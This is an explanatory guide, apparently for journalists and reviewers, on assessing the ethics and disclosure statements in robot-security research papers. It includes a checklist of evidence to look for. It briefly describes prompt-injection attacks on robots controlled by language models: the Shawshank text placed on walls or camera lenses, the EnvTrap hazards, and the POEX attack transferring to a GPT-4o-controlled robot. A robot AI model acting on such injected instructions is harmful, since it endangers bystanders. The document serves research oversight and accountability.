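| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | No deadline in the call | An appendix must say how to get them or why the team can't provide them |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions | Strongly encouraged |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | For high-impact flaws, report it or at least discuss a plan | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |

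The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the most useful rules for studies of robot security flaws. Teams that test other people's systems must explain how they limited the harm, and teams that build new attack tools must discuss how others could misuse them. Final papers must also declare financial interests. Each accepted paper comes with a short public note listing the reviewers' reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns, which is a good place for a journalist to start.

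The USENIX rule on code and data also helps, because a team that skips the ethics section must still explain what it is withholding. In 2026, USENIX accepted ethical reasons for withholding exploits for unpatched flaws, but expected the team to share everything else.

Many attacks on robots appear in machine-learning papers, which are subject to different questions. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist of 16 questions, which Liu and colleagues reprint with their answers in the EnvTrap paper. The checklist covers harmful uses, safeguards on release and approval for research on people, but not whether the team told the company whose product it attacked. ICRA, the largest robotics conference, follows IEEE's general publishing rules. These cover review-board approval for research on people or animals, which applies to volunteers in an experiment but not to a security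 flaw.

Acceptance by a good conference is weak evidence that a team behaved well. S&P and NDSS have ethics committees, but they check only the papers that reviewers flag, and a reviewer focused on the technical work may miss a problem. Hantke and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

### The Menlo Report

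Both S&P and NDSS recommend the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 as an ethical guide for research on computers and networks. It has four principles, the first three taken from the 1979 Belmont Report on research involving people:

- **Respect for persons.** People should be able to choose whether to take part, and researchers should also consider those whom the work affects without their taking part. The journalist in the hacked Jeep had agreed to the test, but the lorry driver behind him had not.
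- **Beneficence.** Researchers should weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit and reduce the harm where they can, for example by using a dummy in place of a person.
- **Justice.** The risks and benefits should fall fairly. If a warning reaches hospitals but not families with the same robot, the families carry more of the risk.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results.

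The principles don't settle hard cases. Publishing an unfixed flaw may help owners but endanger bystanders, and the report has no formula for weighing that benefit against that risk. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed found the report not very "actionable". It is still a good way to notice who has been left out of a paper, and in robot studies that is often the bystander.

### What ethics boards leave out

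Papers sometimes address ethics by citing a university ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States. These boards mainly protect the people a researcher studies. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person whom the researcher interacts with or holds identifiable private information about, which excludes a child whom a hijacked robot might later hit. Under the same rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so the later misuse of a published attack is normally outside their remit. Many boards also lack technical expertise, and many countries have no such boards.

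In a well-known case, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux project, without its developers' consent, to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's review board had decided that this was not research on people, and S&P accepted the paper for 2021, but the developers objected strongly. Several interviewees linked the conferences' new ethics committees to the dispute.

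The NDSS Symposium now warns researchers that an exemption from an ethics board may not be enough, and CCS describes approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. In the EnvTrap study, ten volunteers looked at pictures and judged whether a robot's next action would be dangerous. The paper says this didn't need a board's approval, which is plausible, but that claim covers only the volunteers, not the tests on physical robots or the release of the attack.

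### Three ethics statements compared

The table compares three papers from 2025 and 2026. This very small, hand-picked sample illustrates what to look for but can't show how common any omission is. Two papers, on Shawshank and EnvTrap, present new attacks. The third, *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026), tests a defence that decides whether a robot under attack can safely carry on.

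| | Shawshank | EnvTrap | RobResilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test setting | Simulation | Simulation and physical robots | Simulation |
| Whom the team told | "All affected" model providers | Nobody mentioned | Nobody mentioned |
| Dates | 45 days' notice, no calendar dates | None | None |
| Reply | Still waiting | None reported | None reported |
| Hardware precautions | Not needed | Chose hazards it could reset safely | Not needed |
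| What the team withheld | Harmful instructions, except from accredited researchers | Nothing specified | Nothing |

A missing disclosure statement can mean different things. Imrell and colleagues imitated the effects of attacks, such as a stopped wheel, without using a real exploit, so they had no manufacturer to warn. One sentence in the paper could have explained this. EnvTrap's omission is harder to excuse because the attack worked on three named models running on physical robots.

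EnvTrap also leaves out safety details about its physical trials. The trials covered all seven of its hazard types, including one in which a robot puts a heat-sensitive object into a heated pan. The paper doesn't say whether the pan was hot, where people stood or how someone could stop the robot, so a reader can't tell whether the team took every sensible precaution.

Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four security conferences for ethics-related terms and found them in 22.3 per cent of the 2024 papers, up from almost none in the late 2000s. But a keyword match doesn't show whether a paper gives a dated record of disclosure or only a vague promise.

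### An assurance and a statement someone can check

EnvTrap answers yes to the NeurIPS checklist question about whether the research follows the conference's code of ethics, and adds that "our work conforms to it," which nobody could test. Its answer on harmful effects is easier to test and doesn't hold up well. The paper claims to discuss both good and bad effects in its conclusion, which mentions only the benefits. It also promises guidelines limiting the code to defensive research, but these would not stop anyone from downloading it.

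The most informative answer is the "no" to the question about statistical uncertainty, where the team admits that its main results are "point estimates without confidence intervals". A reader can confirm this in the results table and knows to treat small differences between models with caution.

The Shawshank paper has both kinds of statement. Li and colleagues write that their research "adheres to ethical standards", which again nobody can check. They also say they contacted the providers, "allowing 45 days for remediation before public disclosure." The second statement is much better because a journalist could ask a provider when the report arrived. With the date and the providers' names, the journalist could also check whether the team had waited the full 45 days.

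Conferences have sometimes encouraged vaguer ethics statements. In 2026, USENIX required teams to attest that "the authors believe the research was done ethically", which even a careless team could sincerely sign. Two of the 20 junior researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the ethics section. Yet more than half of the 20 said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, so writing one may improve the research even when it tells readers little.

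A checkable statement can be short, as in this invented example: "We wrote to the manufacturer's security address on 2 March and received a reply on 5 March. Firmware 2.4 blocked the attack in all 299 trials on 20 May. We have withheld the program that generates the signs." The manufacturer could confirm or dispute the dates, and anyone with the robot could repeat the test. Laflamme's timeline for the Unitree Go2 comes close to this standard.

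### What "simulation only" leaves open

Imrell and colleagues write that their experiments were "simulation-only" and involved no people or real systems. This addresses the risk of harm during the experiments well, since a simulated robot can't injure anyone, but it doesn't cover what others might do with the published work. In the next sentence, they write that the data and settings are openly released.

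The added risk in this case is probably small, because an attacker would need a real exploit to carry out the simulated attacks. Even so, an attacker could learn from the results, for example that disabling both arms in one scenario halted a task that didn't strictly require them.

Testing only in simulation is much less reassuring for Shawshank. Li and colleagues stayed in simulation because the harmful instructions could cause real damage, yet they released the software that writes those instructions. An attacker would also have several places to put the text, since success rates in the tests were between 74 and 75 per cent whether it appeared on the wall, table, floor or camera lens. These rates may not hold on a real robot, but a team can't cite that uncertainty as a safeguard.

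Published attacks can also work on systems other than the ones their developers used. To compare guardrails, Wang and colleagues reused an attack called POEX. They tuned its wording on a small model that anyone can download, then tried it on a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o. Without a guardrail, 53 per cent of the runs ended in harm. Someone who wanted to cause harm could take the same steps.

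A paper should address separately what could have gone wrong during the test and what a stranger could do with the released material. For the released material, it should also say what an attacker would still need, such as access to the room, a particular robot or a missing piece of code.

### A checklist for readers

Different readers can obtain different evidence. Reviewers can ask for missing details through the conference. The absence of full CVE identifiers from an anonymous S&P submission is not a fault, because S&P tells teams to leave them out. Journalists can ask the manufacturer for its account. Funders can do the most, because they can ask for the safety and disclosure plans before the work begins, while conference committees see only finished research.

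Some items won't apply to every study. "Not applicable" is an acceptable answer if the paper gives a reason that the reader can check.

| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Does the test support the claimed danger? | For a claim about injury, measurements from the real machine and matching runs without the attack |
| Did the team stay off other people's machines? | A list of the robots and accounts it used, with written permission for any it didn't own |
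| Did it see anyone's personal data? | The kind and amount of data, when the team stopped, and when it deleted its copies |
| Could someone stop the machine? | A description of a stop that doesn't depend on the robot's computer, and the result of testing it during an attack |
| Did it protect everyone nearby? | The distance people kept, the use of a dummy, and a count of the times someone had to step in |
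| What did an ethics board review? | The decision and its scope, plus a separate account of the risks to bystanders |
| Whom did the team tell? | The names of the manufacturer, model provider and any coordinator, with a case number if there is one |
| When did it tell them? | Calendar dates for the first report, the technical details and publication |
| What did they reply? | A summary or quotation with its date, or "no reply by" a stated date |
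| Does the fix work? | The repaired version and the retest result, with the number of trials for a flaw in an AI model |
| What can owners do now? | A public notice with affected versions and a protective step that the team has tested |
| What did the team release or withhold? | A list of files that matches the public repository, with a reason and a review date for anything withheld |
| How could someone misuse the release? | A description of what an attacker would gain and what they would still need |
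| Who benefits from the finding? | The funding, employers and any security products that the researchers sell |
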